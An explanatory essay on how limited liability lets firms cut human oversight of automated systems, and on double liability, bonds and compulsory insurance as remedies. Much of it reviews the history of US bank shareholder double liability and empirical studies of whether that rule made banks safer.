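# Double liability, bonds and compulsory insurance as ways to make owners bear the losses from automation failures

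## How limited liability leaves owners with too little to lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested in a company. A firm that removes the people from an automated process saves their wages. If the system then fails and the damage exceeds everything the firm owns, the firm goes bankrupt, its shares become worthless, and the people it harmed bear the rest of the loss. Double liability, bonds and compulsory insurance are three ways of making owners pay for more of the harm their company does.

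The remedies predate the automated systems to which people now propose applying them. Before the 1930s, for instance, shareholders of a failed American bank could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' par value (face value), hence the term double liability.

### Why the owners' losses stop

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) note in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that a person who pays $100 for stock can lose only that $100. A bank that lends the company $100, or a supplier who delivers $100 of goods on credit, also risks $100. But the lender can get back only the loan and the interest, whereas the shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, however much that is.

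Easterbrook and Fischel offer six reasons for limited liability, most of which concern passive investors. A large company needs more capital than its managers have, so it raises money from many people who know little about the business and take no part in running it. If each of them stood to lose a house as well as the shares, each would have to watch the managers closely. They would also have to watch one another, because the richest shareholders would pay for those who had nothing. Spreading savings over many companies, which normally reduces risk, would increase it, since any one bankruptcy could take everything. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so shares would have no single market price. Managers would turn down risky projects with good average returns, because their investors could no longer easily absorb the loss from a failure. Limited liability removes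 these problems and makes capital cheaper.

Limited liability lets shareholders collect all the gains from a risky activity while paying only part of its costs. Easterbrook and Fischel accept this but think critics exaggerate the problem. Lenders, employees and suppliers know that a company may fail to pay them, and they charge for the risk. Banks that lend to small companies commonly ask the owners for personal guarantees, which cancel limited liability for that loan. But accident victims never agreed to bear the risk and had no chance to charge for it. To protect them, Easterbrook and Fischel rely mainly on insurance, which they think companies have their own reasons to buy. They also warn that cutting back limited liability might cost more in lost investment than it saved by reducing harm.

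Hansmann and Kraakman focus on accident victims in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. (A tort is a wrong, such as a careless injury, for which the victim can sue without having had a contract.) An owner with limited liability for torts spends too little on precautions. He or she also invests too much in hazardous businesses, because a venture can benefit its shareholders even when its costs to society exceed its benefits. Debt makes both problems worse. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid before accident victims and unsecured lenders rank equally with them, so a company funded mostly by loans has little of its owners' money available to victims.

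Hansmann and Kraakman also collected signs that companies structure their business to escape liability. Tobacco and hazardous-waste firms had moved dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries, and after the Exxon Valdez oil spill Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. The statistical evidence they cite is weaker. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that the number of small firms grew unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, but they did not report how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, and the motive of escaping liability is inferred from the pattern.

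### The judgment-proof problem

Limited liability is one case of the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant cannot pay what a court orders him to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

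The gap can be stated exactly. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, h the harm, and y the firm's assets, with y smaller than h. The best level of care for everyone taken together minimises

x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Now take a firm that looks only at average outcomes and is under strict liability, meaning that it must pay for any accident it causes, careless or not. It minimises

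x + p(x)y.

Such a firm increases its spending on care until the last dollar spent reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. Since y is less than h, it stops too early, and if y is small enough, it takes no care at all.

Shavell's second result gives a reason to doubt Easterbrook and Fischel's hope that companies will insure voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. In the model, an injurer who considers only average outcomes and has less money than he might owe buys no insurance. Real companies do buy liability insurance, but the argument suggests that they have the least reason to buy it for disasters that would bankrupt them many times over.

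*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a survey by an employee of a company that insures AI, describes several factors that the basic model omits, some of which give owners more reason to take care. One, which Trout takes from the economist T. Randolph Beard, is that a firm close to bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money that creditors and victims would otherwise take, so safety costs its owners slightly less than it appears to. This effect is tiny when accidents are rare. A more important factor is that owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout reports, found that this can push care above the efficient level when an accident is the main threat to the firm's survival. When the main threat is ordinary unprofitability, it pushes care even lower than the basic model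 predicts, which is a concern for young companies that are losing money.

An expected government rescue has the same effect as having too few assets, because both limit what owners can lose. Trout, following the insurance literature, calls this "charity hazard" and expects it to be strongest in industries that have become too important for a government to let fail.

### A firm that drops its reviewers

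Human oversight here means people with the time, information and authority to check, stop or reverse what an automated system does, so an employee who clicks "approve" four hundred times an hour does not count. The deployer, which puts the system to work, usually decides how much oversight there will be, rather than the developer, which built it. Based on 2025 finances, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover, while many AI start-ups could not. A deployer may be far smaller than any of those four companies, or a small subsidiary of a large one, and this affects how often the judgment-proof problem arises.

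Suppose a deployer's equity (the total value of its shares) is $100m. The owners paid in $40m, and the rest is later growth. The firm spends $3m a year on human reviewers, who reduce the annual chance of a disastrous failure from 1.1% to 0.1%. A failure would cost outsiders $1bn. The firm is strictly liable and has no debt or insurance. Its owners consider only average outcomes, which is roughly true of people who hold shares in many companies. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

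| Per year | Keep the reviewers | Drop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of reviewers | $3m | $0 |
| Chance of failure | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Expected harm to outsiders, before compensation | $1m | $11m |
| Owners' expected loss | $0.1m | $1.1m |
| Reviewers plus expected harm | $4m | $11m |
| Reviewers plus owners' expected loss | $3.1m | $1.1m |

Dropping the reviewers saves $3m a year but adds $10m a year to the expected harm. The owners' expected loss rises by only $1m a year, because they can lose at most $100m in a failure. They are $2m a year better off without the reviewers, so they drop them. If a failure happens, its victims bear at least $900m of the damage.

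(The owners' loss is $100m and not $40m because what they lose is what the shares are worth on the day, including the profits that investors expected from them. The $40m matters only for a rule that charges shareholders according to what they paid in.)

In general, owners gain by dropping oversight when

saving > added probability of failure × owners' loss in a failure.

Removing the reviewers saves the owners $3m and adds a 1% chance of a failure that would cost them $100m, which is an expected loss of only $1m. Keeping the reviewers would pay only if the owners stood to lose more than $300m per failure ($3m / 0.01), three times what they can lose now.

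Limited liability distorts this decision only when the reviewers cost between $1m and $10m a year. The owners would keep cheaper reviewers out of self-interest, and dropping more expensive ones would be right for everyone, at least on these numbers. The range widens as the possible harm grows relative to the firm's value. If debt financed half of the firm's $100m value, the owners would have only $50m to lose and would drop any reviewers who cost more than $500,000 a year.

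The owners' calculation would be the same if the harm were $10bn instead of $1bn. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* likewise argues that once damages are large enough to bankrupt an AI developer, the company has no further financial reason to care how much larger they get.

The condition is more sensitive to the added probability, which nobody knows very well. If overconfident owners believe that dropping the reviewers adds only half a percentage point of risk when it actually adds a full one, the amount they need at stake doubles to $600m.

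Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, than under strict liability. A firm that takes proper care escapes liability for negligence altogether, instead of merely making it less likely. In this example the difference is small. If a court would treat the reviewers as part of proper care, the owners compare $3m with the whole 1.1% chance of losing their stake. The threshold falls from $300m to about $273m, but they still drop the reviewers. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases tend to ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, and seldom ask whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might therefore not regard dropping the reviewers as careless. The firm would then owe nothing with or without them, and liability would give the owners no reason to keep them.

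### Deterrence and selection

The example so far has described deterrence, in which people calculate what they could lose and the prospect of that loss changes what firms choose. Deterrence works only on people who respond to that prospect, and Trout doubts that some company leaders do. He asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash against a major accident. He suspects they would not, because the race for market share matters more to them. He presents this only as an intuition, but it is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a condition with three terms.

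Selection is a different process, which changes which firms survive and grow without anyone having to calculate. If the managers of two firms never think about liability, but one firm employs reviewers, the other has $3m more each year to cut prices or expand, and in most years nothing goes wrong. A measure could deter well and still leave the careful firm at a disadvantage against rivals that ignore the risk. Making careless firms pay for the risk each year could drive them out even if it changed no one's mind.

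The most direct remedy would be for a regulator to order the firm to keep its reviewers. Shavell counts safety regulation among the possible remedies but sees two limits. The regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to consider whether it should be in the business at all.

The other approach is to increase what owners stand to lose or reduce what they save. Extra liability for shareholders raises the owners' loss because claimants can collect from shareholders once the firm's assets run out. A bond, which is money or a guarantee that the firm puts up in advance and forfeits if it causes harm, also raises the owners' loss. This secures the sum before anyone can pay it out as dividends. Compulsory insurance reduces the saving from operating without reviewers, since a firm without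 them should pay a higher premium. However, according to Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the improvement in care depends on insurers' ability to observe the firm's precautions.

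## What double liability required of bank shareholders

If a national bank failed, the owner of a share with a par value of $100 lost the share, as in any company. If the bank's assets did not cover its debts, the owner also owed up to $100 more, however large the shortfall. Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, points out that this was still limited liability, with a higher limit.

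Under the federal rule, shareholders were liable "equally and ratably, and not one for another". If the shortfall came to 60% of the bank's capital, each owner of a $100 share owed $60, even if the other shareholders could not pay. The rule covered the bank's "contracts, debts, and engagements" and did not mention torts. Congress wrote it to protect depositors, lenders and holders of banknotes, who had all chosen to deal with the bank, and not to protect accident victims.

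Double liability less than doubled what bank shareholders could lose, because besides the capital they had paid in, they also owned the bank's surplus, which was largely past profits. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, report that paid-in capital made up about half of total equity on average at state-chartered banks. A $100 share might therefore represent $200 of equity, so liability for another $100 raised the possible loss by half.

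### From state charters to federal law

Pennsylvania adopted double liability in 1808 and dropped it in 1810. New York had it from 1827 to 1829, replaced it with a state-sponsored scheme to insure banknotes, and brought it back in 1850. Early versions in three New England states applied only if managers had run the bank badly, which could take years to prove in court.

Double liability spread faster around 1850, when several states passed "free banking" laws. These let anyone who met set conditions open a bank without a special act of the legislature. Free banks had to back their notes with bonds, which protected noteholders but not depositors. Bodenhorn found that six states adopted double liability together with free banking or looser chartering rules, to protect the banks' other creditors.

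The U.S. Congress put double liability into federal law in February 1863, in section 12 of the act that created national banks, and reworded it in the *National Bank Act* of June 1864. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) dates the clause to 1864, but the 1863 act already contains it. Senator John Sherman of Ohio told the Senate that a bank's creditors should have "something more than the stock to fall back upon". He also wanted to keep shareholders and directors out of "hazardous operations". Sherman was therefore seeking both compensation and deterrence, and a rule can do well at one but badly at the other.

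Mitchener and Richardson report in *Skin in the Game* that by 1910, 31 states imposed double liability on the banks they chartered, and Colorado and California had stricter rules. Six more states adopted it between 1911 and 1914, several of them apparently in reaction to the banking panic of 1907. Idaho's supreme court struck down that state's version in 1923. In 1929, 38 states had double liability or something stricter. Part of its appeal was that it cost states little. Aldunate and colleagues note that 32 of the 39 states that ever adopted the rule did so before they had a banking department to supervise banks.

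### Stricter rules, and capital requirements

Colorado had triple liability, under which the owner of a $100 share could owe $200 more. California and much of nineteenth-century Britain had unlimited liability. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*, California's rule was pro rata, so each shareholder owed a proportional part of the unpaid debts, while Britain's was joint and several, so creditors could pursue any one shareholder for the full amount.

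Suppose a bank with 1,000 shares of $100 each fails, and its debts exceed its assets by $300,000.

| Rule | Most that the owner of one share could owe, beyond losing the share |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary limited liability | $0 |
| Double liability | $100 |
| Triple liability (Colorado) | $200 |
| Unlimited, pro rata (California) | $300 |
| Unlimited, joint and several (Britain) | $300,000, if nobody else could pay |

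The wealth of the other shareholders matters to a shareholder only under the British rule. Double liability therefore avoided one of Easterbrook and Fischel's main objections to abolishing limited liability, that investors would have to monitor one another. Creditors still had to monitor the shareholders, because a shareholder's promise of another $100 was worth only what that shareholder could pay.

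A capital requirement also puts more of the owners' money at risk, but the money is in the bank before anything goes wrong. Suppose two banks each have assets of $1m. The first has $200,000 from its owners and owes depositors $800,000. The second has $100,000 from its owners, who are liable for a further $100,000, and owes depositors $900,000. Both banks lose $150,000 on bad loans. The first has $850,000 left against debts of $800,000 and stays open. The second is $50,000 short and fails. If its shareholders pay only half of that shortfall, its depositors lose $25,000.

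But the shareholders of the second bank could use their other $100,000 in the meantime. Aldunate and colleagues count this as an advantage of double liability when shareholders are short of cash, to be weighed against the difficulty of collecting the money later. In 1864 Congress accepted a surplus in place of double liability from some banks. It exempted shareholders of existing state banks that had at least $5m of paid-in capital and a surplus of 20%, but those banks had to maintain the surplus and could pay no dividends while it was below that level.

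### How receivers collected the money

Sherman's committee chose to state the liability and leave the means of enforcing it to future Congresses. As a result, receivers and judges worked out much of the procedure case by case. Mitchener and Richardson count more than 50 rulings by the U.S. Supreme Court and hundreds by lower courts.

When a national bank failed, a receiver took it over, sold its assets and worked out how far the proceeds would fall short of its debts. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who chartered national banks, then ordered an assessment on shareholders, a fixed sum per share up to its par value. The receiver sent the demand to the shareholders on the bank's books and sued those who did not pay. Bank officers had to keep an up-to-date list of shareholders' names, addresses and holdings, which creditors could inspect. This duty is still in the U.S. Code,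 under the heading *List of shareholders*.

Selling a bank's assets could take years, so the courts let the Comptroller order several assessments during that time. Shareholders who delayed owed interest from the date of the assessment. Tufts and Tufts explain that a shareholder who owed $100 on his stock and had $100 on deposit at the bank could not cancel one against the other. He had to pay the $100 in full and then wait with the other depositors for whatever fraction of his deposit the receiver could return. If a shareholder had died, the receiver could claim against the estate, alongside its other unsecured creditors. From 1930, a receiver could settle for less than the full amount with the approval of the Comptroller and a court.

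### What creditors got back

Shareholders paid about half of what they owed. *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders*, a 1992 legal history by the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, reports that receivers of national banks collected $68.4m from shareholders between 1865 and 1934. That was about 51% of the assessments and equalled 28.3% of creditors' losses at those banks.

Tufts and Tufts, using cumulative results that the Comptroller's office published in 1939, give a larger total but almost the same rate: $95m out of $181m, or 52%. The assessments supplied 16% of what receivers paid to depositors and other uninsured creditors. Those creditors had claims of $942.9m and received $593.3m, so they lost about $350m. Without the assessments they would have lost up to $445m. Double liability therefore reduced their losses by roughly a fifth, or somewhat less after collection costs.

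Collections varied widely around the average. In a tenth of the receiverships that made assessments, shareholders paid less than 18% of what they owed, and in another tenth they paid more than 85%. Receivers in Delaware collected 85% overall and those in the District of Columbia 16%. Depositors lost money in 80% of the 2,699 receiverships that Tufts and Tufts examined, although Sherman had predicted that the extra liability would make creditors' security "ample beyond all danger". In 1,140 of these receiverships, examiners judged that the bank's worthless assets alone exceeded its capital.

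Macey and Miller think 51% was a reasonable result, since bank failures would have driven many shareholders into personal bankruptcy. This is the judgment-proof problem again, but with the shareholders unable to pay instead of the company. A shopkeeper who legally owed $100 might not have had it after the town's bank failed.

### Selling the shares before the failure

Insiders usually knew first that a bank was in trouble. To escape liability, some "sold" their shares to an associate who had no money, on the understanding that the seller would remain the real owner. Courts still held these sellers liable. Even after a genuine sale, the seller could remain liable until the bank recorded the new owner, unless the seller had tried in good faith to report the sale and the bank had neglected its books. Shareholders also could not avoid liability by registering shares in their children's names.

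Shareholders could remain liable after selling their shares. In some states, according to Aldunate and colleagues, sellers stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer became insolvent, even if the bank had been open for business on the day of the sale. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 kept national bank shareholders liable for shares they had transferred within sixty days before the bank failed, or knowing that it was about to fail, if the buyer could not pay.

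Owners could also try to avoid double liability by holding their bank shares through a company with few other assets, which would then be the only shareholder to assess. The courts allowed receivers to charge the holding company's own shareholders instead. The Supreme Court applied this broadly in *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). According to law.co's summary of the opinions, the majority held liable both the people who had exchanged their bank shares for holding company shares and the investors who had bought holding company shares for cash. The dissenters objected that Congress had never authorised this and that some of the buyers did not know they were taking on this risk.

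### Repeal

By the time of *Anderson v. Abbott*, Congress had ended double liability for most banks. The rule had suited banks with a few wealthy owners. In Bodenhorn's sample of 610 banks from 1810 to 1864, those with double liability had only about an eighth as many shareholders as otherwise similar banks without it, although this comparison cannot establish that the rule was the cause. In the 1920s ownership spread to many people who had no part in running the bank. They bought while prices were rising and, as Macey and Miller suggest, may not have considered the liability that came with their shares.

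During the Depression, these shareholders were assessed for bank failures they had done nothing to cause, when many of them were already in financial trouble. Depositors gained little from pursuing them. Mitchener and Richardson add that banks badly needed new capital, but investors were reluctant to buy shares that could leave them owing more money if the bank failed. Federal deposit insurance, which Congress enacted in 1933, offered depositors surer protection.

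Congress ended the rule in stages, which the U.S. Code sets out:

- Shares that national banks issued after 16 June 1933 carried no extra liability.
- For older shares, the liability ended on 1 July 1937, provided that the bank had announced this in a local newspaper at least six months before. A bank that missed the date could publish a notice later and wait six months.
- In 1953 Congress told the Comptroller to publish the notice for any bank that had still not done so.
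- In 1959 it repealed the old liability sections, by then a dead letter.

Most prominent national banks ended double liability on the first date available to them. States then ended it for their own banks, partly because they feared those banks would switch to national charters, though some states had to amend their constitutions first. At least 15 states ended it only for banks that joined the federal deposit insurance scheme.

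In 1934 the Comptroller suggested that banks build up a surplus equal to their common stock, which would give creditors the same protection as the assessments. The next year Congress required national banks to retain a tenth of their net earnings until they reached that level. A bank that reached it already held the extra $100 per share, so a receiver did not have to collect it from shareholders.

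Macey and Miller believe that the United States "took a wrong turn" when it replaced double liability with government deposit insurance. They think the rule worked, since creditors recovered a useful part of their losses and the courts enforced the assessments. In their view, Congress repealed it because shareholders were angry.

Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, treat double liability as a contract and ask whether it suited the people bound by it. Shareholders of a large bank could once gain from it, because depositors who trusted their guarantee would accept lower interest. Wilson and Kane argue that the guarantee became less effective as ownership dispersed. The shocks of the early 1930s eliminated the remaining benefit to shareholders, and large banks no longer had a reason to defend the rule once deposit insurance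 reassured depositors without the shareholders' guarantee.

This explains the politics of repeal better than it answers Macey and Miller, because a rule that makes owners pay for other people's losses may be worth having even if the owners would never choose it. But dispersed ownership is also a practical difficulty, since a receiver has to find and sue every shareholder. Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020), in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, propose a new version of double liability for the largest financial firms, with a fixed maximum that is higher for firms that matter more in the financial network. They think conditions now favour it, partly because institutions, rather than individuals with modest savings, hold most of the shares.

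## Whether double liability made banks safer

Shareholders with more to lose should want their bank to take fewer risks, and Senator Sherman expected them to. Economists have tested this by comparing banks under double liability with banks under ordinary limited liability, which they call single liability. Their results conflict, partly because some counted failures while others measured how much banks borrowed, how much their share prices moved or how fast depositors withdrew their money.

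Double liability is useful to study because, unlike a capital requirement, it brought in no extra money until after a bank had failed. Aldunate and colleagues reason that if banks subject to it failed less often, it must have been because someone behaved differently.

### Failures during the Depression

Aldunate and colleagues followed 4,222 state-chartered banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933. They compared banks in six states with single liability (Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia) with banks in neighbouring states that had double liability (Georgia, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania).

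The two areas in each pair had to lie in the same Federal Reserve district, because banking panics were regional and the regional Federal Reserve Banks followed different policies. They also had to have similar failure rates among national banks, which had double liability everywhere, so their failure rates indicated how hard the Depression had hit each area. Small banks failed much more often than large ones, so the researchers dropped banks that had no counterpart of similar size across the border. This left eight pairs of areas.

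The study counted a bank as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, if another bank took it over, or if it had to raise new capital to replace losses. Takeovers were included because most of them during the Depression were rescues. In 84% of the takeovers with complete records, the two banks wrote down their paid-in capital.

| Share of banks, 1929 to February 1933 | Double liability | Single liability | p-value of the gap |
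| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any distress | 28.6% | 37.0% | 0.03 |
| Closed permanently | 15.5% | 18.6% | 0.33 |
| Taken over | 8.5% | 14.4% | 0.10 |
| Closed for a time | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.45 |
| Raised capital after losses | 2.1% | 2.8% | 0.55 |
| Closed permanently or taken over | 24.0% | 33.0% | 0.04 |

(The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large by chance if liability made no difference. Researchers commonly want it below 0.05.)

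Single-liability banks had a 29% higher rate of distress than double-liability banks and did worse in all eight pairs. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to end in a takeover, but only the combined figures are statistically significant.

Banks in the same state shared a legislature, a regulator and much of their economy, so this is closer to a comparison of 12 states than of 4,222 banks. The p-value of 0.03 for the 8.4-point gap in distress allows for these shared conditions. If the banks were independent of one another, the gap would be more than four standard errors from zero, which would be very strong evidence.

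The single-liability states may simply have had a worse Depression, in which case their national banks should also have done worse. When Aldunate and colleagues used national banks as a benchmark, the gap grew to 10 points, but its p-value rose to 0.105 and its sign changed in one pair, Missouri and Kentucky. They had already chosen areas where national banks failed at similar rates, so this second adjustment may mostly have added noise. Still, the result is statistically significant by one reasonable method but not by another.

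They also checked whether single-liability states had weaker regulation in general. They scored each state's restrictions on risky lending and the quality of its regulator, and found no consistent difference. Controlling for all the regulatory differences at once reduced the gap to 6.3 points, though this added five variables to a comparison of 12 states.

Another worry is that reckless bankers in single-liability states chose state charters to avoid the double liability of a national charter. To test this, the researchers looked only at banks with too little capital for a national charter, and the gap was, if anything, larger. It also grew, to 10.3 points, when they left out banks in the big cities where other banks kept their reserves.

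It is less clear what the single-liability banks did wrong. In 1928 both groups had liabilities of about 82% of their assets and held similar amounts of cash. Aldunate and colleagues infer that single-liability banks had made riskier loans before 1929, or had gambled to recover their first losses afterwards. They could not observe either directly, because many banks' published accounts put loans and securities together on one line. (A university catalogue still lists their study as a working paper, so it may not have been through a journal's peer review.)

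### Depositors with less reason to watch

Double liability also gave depositors less reason to watch their banks, because they could expect shareholders to cover part of any loss. Before federal deposit insurance, depositors who suspected that a bank was making bad loans had good reason to withdraw their money, and bankers who feared this had good reason to lend carefully. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) presents a model in which weaker monitoring by depositors can cancel out the added caution of shareholders.

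A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. A bank has $20 from its shareholders and $80 from depositors, and pays no interest. If it lends the $100 safely, it gets back $110 and the owners are left with $30. If it lends recklessly, it has a 70% chance of getting back $125 and a 30% chance of losing everything. The reckless loans return only $87.50 on average. But under single liability the owners keep $45 if the loans succeed and owe nothing more if they fail, an average of $31.50, so they prefer the reckless loans. Under double liability they would also owe $20 if the bank failed. Their average return from the reckless loans would fall to $25.50, so they would lend safely.

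Now suppose that depositors watch the bank and have an even chance of discovering reckless loans in time. If they do, they demand their money, and the bank has to sell its loans for $90. It pays depositors their $80 and the owners keep $10. The risk of discovery lowers the value of the gamble from $31.50 to $20.75 for the owners of a bank with single liability.

In this example, watchful depositors deter the owners from gambling more than double liability does. If double liability makes depositors stop watching altogether, the gamble is worth $25.50 to the owners, compared with $20.75 under single liability with watchful depositors. If safe lending left the owners with $23 instead of $30, they would gamble under double liability but not under single liability.

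The effect can matter even if depositors still watch their banks to some extent. In the full model, they receive warnings of varying reliability, and under double liability they must be more certain before they withdraw. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

Anderson and colleagues therefore turned to New York, where state banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where they had single liability. They used only members of the Federal Reserve System, because state-chartered members faced the same capital, reserve and branching rules as national banks. Their sample was 302 banks outside the largest cities. They measured the difference between state-chartered and national banks in each state, then compared the two differences. If the other effects of a state charter were the same in both states, they cancel out. However, only 58 of the 302 banks had single liability.

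The study found no detectable effect of double liability on how much cash or capital banks held relative to their assets between the end of 1925 and the middle of 1929. In most estimates, single-liability banks held slightly more of both. These results do not establish that the effect was zero, but even at the end of the plausible range most favourable to double liability, it would have raised banks' cash ratios by only about a fifth of a standard deviation and their capital ratios by an eighth.

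This is compatible with the study of failures, because Aldunate and colleagues also found no consistent difference in cash or leverage before the Depression. They did find a difference in how many banks later got into trouble, which cash and capital ratios had not predicted. Their comparison of state banks in New York with state banks in the part of New Jersey in the same Federal Reserve district shows five points more distress under single liability, but the standard error is 4.2 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question from these two states alone.

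### Why single-liability banks lost more deposits

Anderson and colleagues found that during the Depression, single-liability banks lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than comparable double-liability banks. That gap was nearly as large as the median bank's entire six-month decline in deposits, 2.79%. The researchers found no such difference during the boom, when few depositors expected their bank to fail.

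They interpret the withdrawals as discipline by depositors, who had no claim on the shareholders of single-liability banks and so watched those banks more closely and left sooner. The banks did not want to lose these deposits. Depositors withdrew them even though single-liability banks in New Jersey paid higher interest than national banks there throughout the period and raised their rates by more, after allowing for falling prices, as the Depression went on.

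Aldunate and colleagues interpret the same kind of withdrawals as a response to the worse condition of single-liability banks. In their sample, deposits at surviving banks fell by about 33% under double liability and by 4.5 percentage points more under single liability, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The deposit figures alone cannot separate these explanations. Anderson and colleagues compared banks with similar cash and capital, but two such banks could have very different loans, and people in a small town may have known which local borrowers had stopped paying. Higher interest rates cannot separate the explanations either, since depositors could have demanded higher rates to make up for the missing shareholders' guarantee or because they distrusted the bank's loans.

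The failure rates favour the second explanation. Single-liability banks failed more often, which they should not have done if watchful depositors had kept them careful. Using the Federal Reserve's records of what caused each closure, Aldunate and colleagues found that borrowers' failure to repay on time contributed most to the extra closures at single-liability banks. Heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30% as much. This makes it less likely that double liability helped mainly by keeping depositors calm, rather than by making owners careful.

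They add that the largest gap was in takeovers, which are unlikely to follow a sudden run. But the Federal Reserve did not record why banks were taken over, so this part of the argument rests on what usually happens in a run. Bad loans probably explain most of the extra failures, but that does not rule out a separate effect on depositors. A depositor who expects to recover more if a bank fails has less reason to rush to withdraw, whatever the condition of the bank's loans.

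### Bankers with some of their wealth out of reach

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2019) compares bank presidents who had different amounts of family wealth at risk, rather than states with different banking laws. It covers New England banks between 1867 and 1880, whose presidents owned large blocks of shares that carried double liability. Under the old common law, a wife's property became her husband's when they married, so a receiver could pursue it if his bank failed. From the 1840s, New England states passed laws that let newly married women keep their own property. A president who had married before his state's law therefore had the whole family's wealth at risk, while one who had married afterwards could lose only his own.

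Presidents with less at risk ran their banks less carefully. Their banks borrowed more relative to capital, and more often renewed bad loans and broke the lending rules. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effect was stronger for men with richer wives, as expected if it came from the protection of the wives' property.

Men who married later were often younger, and a man who first marries at 40 may lend differently from one who marries at 22. Koudijs and colleagues therefore adjusted for the president's age, his age at first marriage and the state or county he lived in. After these adjustments, whether a president fell under the old regime or the new was mostly a matter of luck. States passed their laws in different years, and some men had remarried after a first wife died, which could move them to the new regime.

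This study is the most convincing evidence that exposure to loss changes how bankers behave, because it compares banks that operated at the same time, in the same places and under the same regulations. But all of the banks had double liability, so the study shows what happened when part of a banker's wealth was out of a receiver's reach. It does not estimate what would have happened without double liability.

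It may also explain why Anderson and colleagues found so little effect before 1929. They point out that depositors could easily tell a national bank from a state bank, because a national bank had to have "National" in its name. It must have been much harder to find out whether a bank's president had married before or after a change in property law. Depositors in New England therefore had little reason to become less watchful when a president had more at risk, so the effect on the banker could appear without an opposite effect on depositors.

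Caution could also do harm if bankers with more to lose refused loans to risky but worthwhile businesses. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect among about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which required a large initial investment, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the presidents managing that capital had married before or after the change in the law. This is somewhat reassuring, though steam power is only one kind of investment.

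### Leverage is an ambiguous measure of risk

Many of the other studies measured leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its owners' capital. A bank with $10 of assets for every $1 of capital is insolvent once its assets lose more than a tenth of their value, so higher leverage normally means more risk. Leverage is harder to interpret under double liability. Owners who would lose more in a failure may choose to borrow less. But depositors who can collect from shareholders may accept a bank with less capital. If they also expect it to lend more carefully, it can borrow more and still be the safer bank.

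Bodenhorn sets out how creditors might value the shareholders' promise. Let A be a bank's assets and K its paid-in capital, so that its measured leverage is A/K. Let ρ be the probability of an assessment and α the fraction of it that shareholders would pay. Creditors can then treat the promise as extra capital worth ραK, and from their point of view leverage is

A / (K + ραK).

Suppose a bank has $100,000 of capital and $200,000 of assets. Its shareholders are liable for up to another $100,000 if it fails, and creditors value that promise at 25 cents on the dollar, so they treat it as another $25,000 of capital. The bank can then expand its assets to $250,000 without looking riskier to them, although its measured leverage rises from 2 to 2.5.

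Bodenhorn found that leverage rose by about 25 percentage points at banks in New York and Rhode Island after those states adopted double liability. He concluded that creditors gave shareholders' extra liability some value but did not count on collecting all of it. Banknote prices also suggest that creditors valued it, since notes traded at smaller discounts after a state adopted double liability that protected only noteholders.

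He reports similar results from earlier research. Macey and Miller found that banks with double liability held less capital than other banks. Lewis Evans and Neil Quigley found that the ratio of capital to deposits was about 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower at Scottish banks with unlimited liability than at other Scottish banks.

Mitchener and Richardson found the opposite. A conference draft of their study used yearly averages for state banks in every state from 1910 to 1955, a total of 2,208 observations. Banks had about $7.80 of assets per dollar of capital under double liability and $11.30 without it. Most of this difference has other causes. States mostly abolished double liability in the late 1930s, shortly before leverage rose almost everywhere. Adjusting for differences between years and between states reduced the gap from about $3.50 to $0.70. Also comparing state banks with national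 banks in the same state reduced it to about $0.50, which is still statistically significant.

Their estimates for other measures vary more with the adjustments used. The ratio of capital to loans shows how much of its lending a bank could lose before it became insolvent. Under double liability, this ratio was 3.1 percentage points lower in the raw data, 0.2 points higher after adjustment for state and year, 0.8 points lower with national banks as the only benchmark, and 1.7 points higher with all the adjustments together. Mitchener and Richardson prefer the last figure, which would mean that double liability made banks more cautious. They also warn that banking varied so much over time and between places that a researcher could get almost any result by choosing particular years or states.

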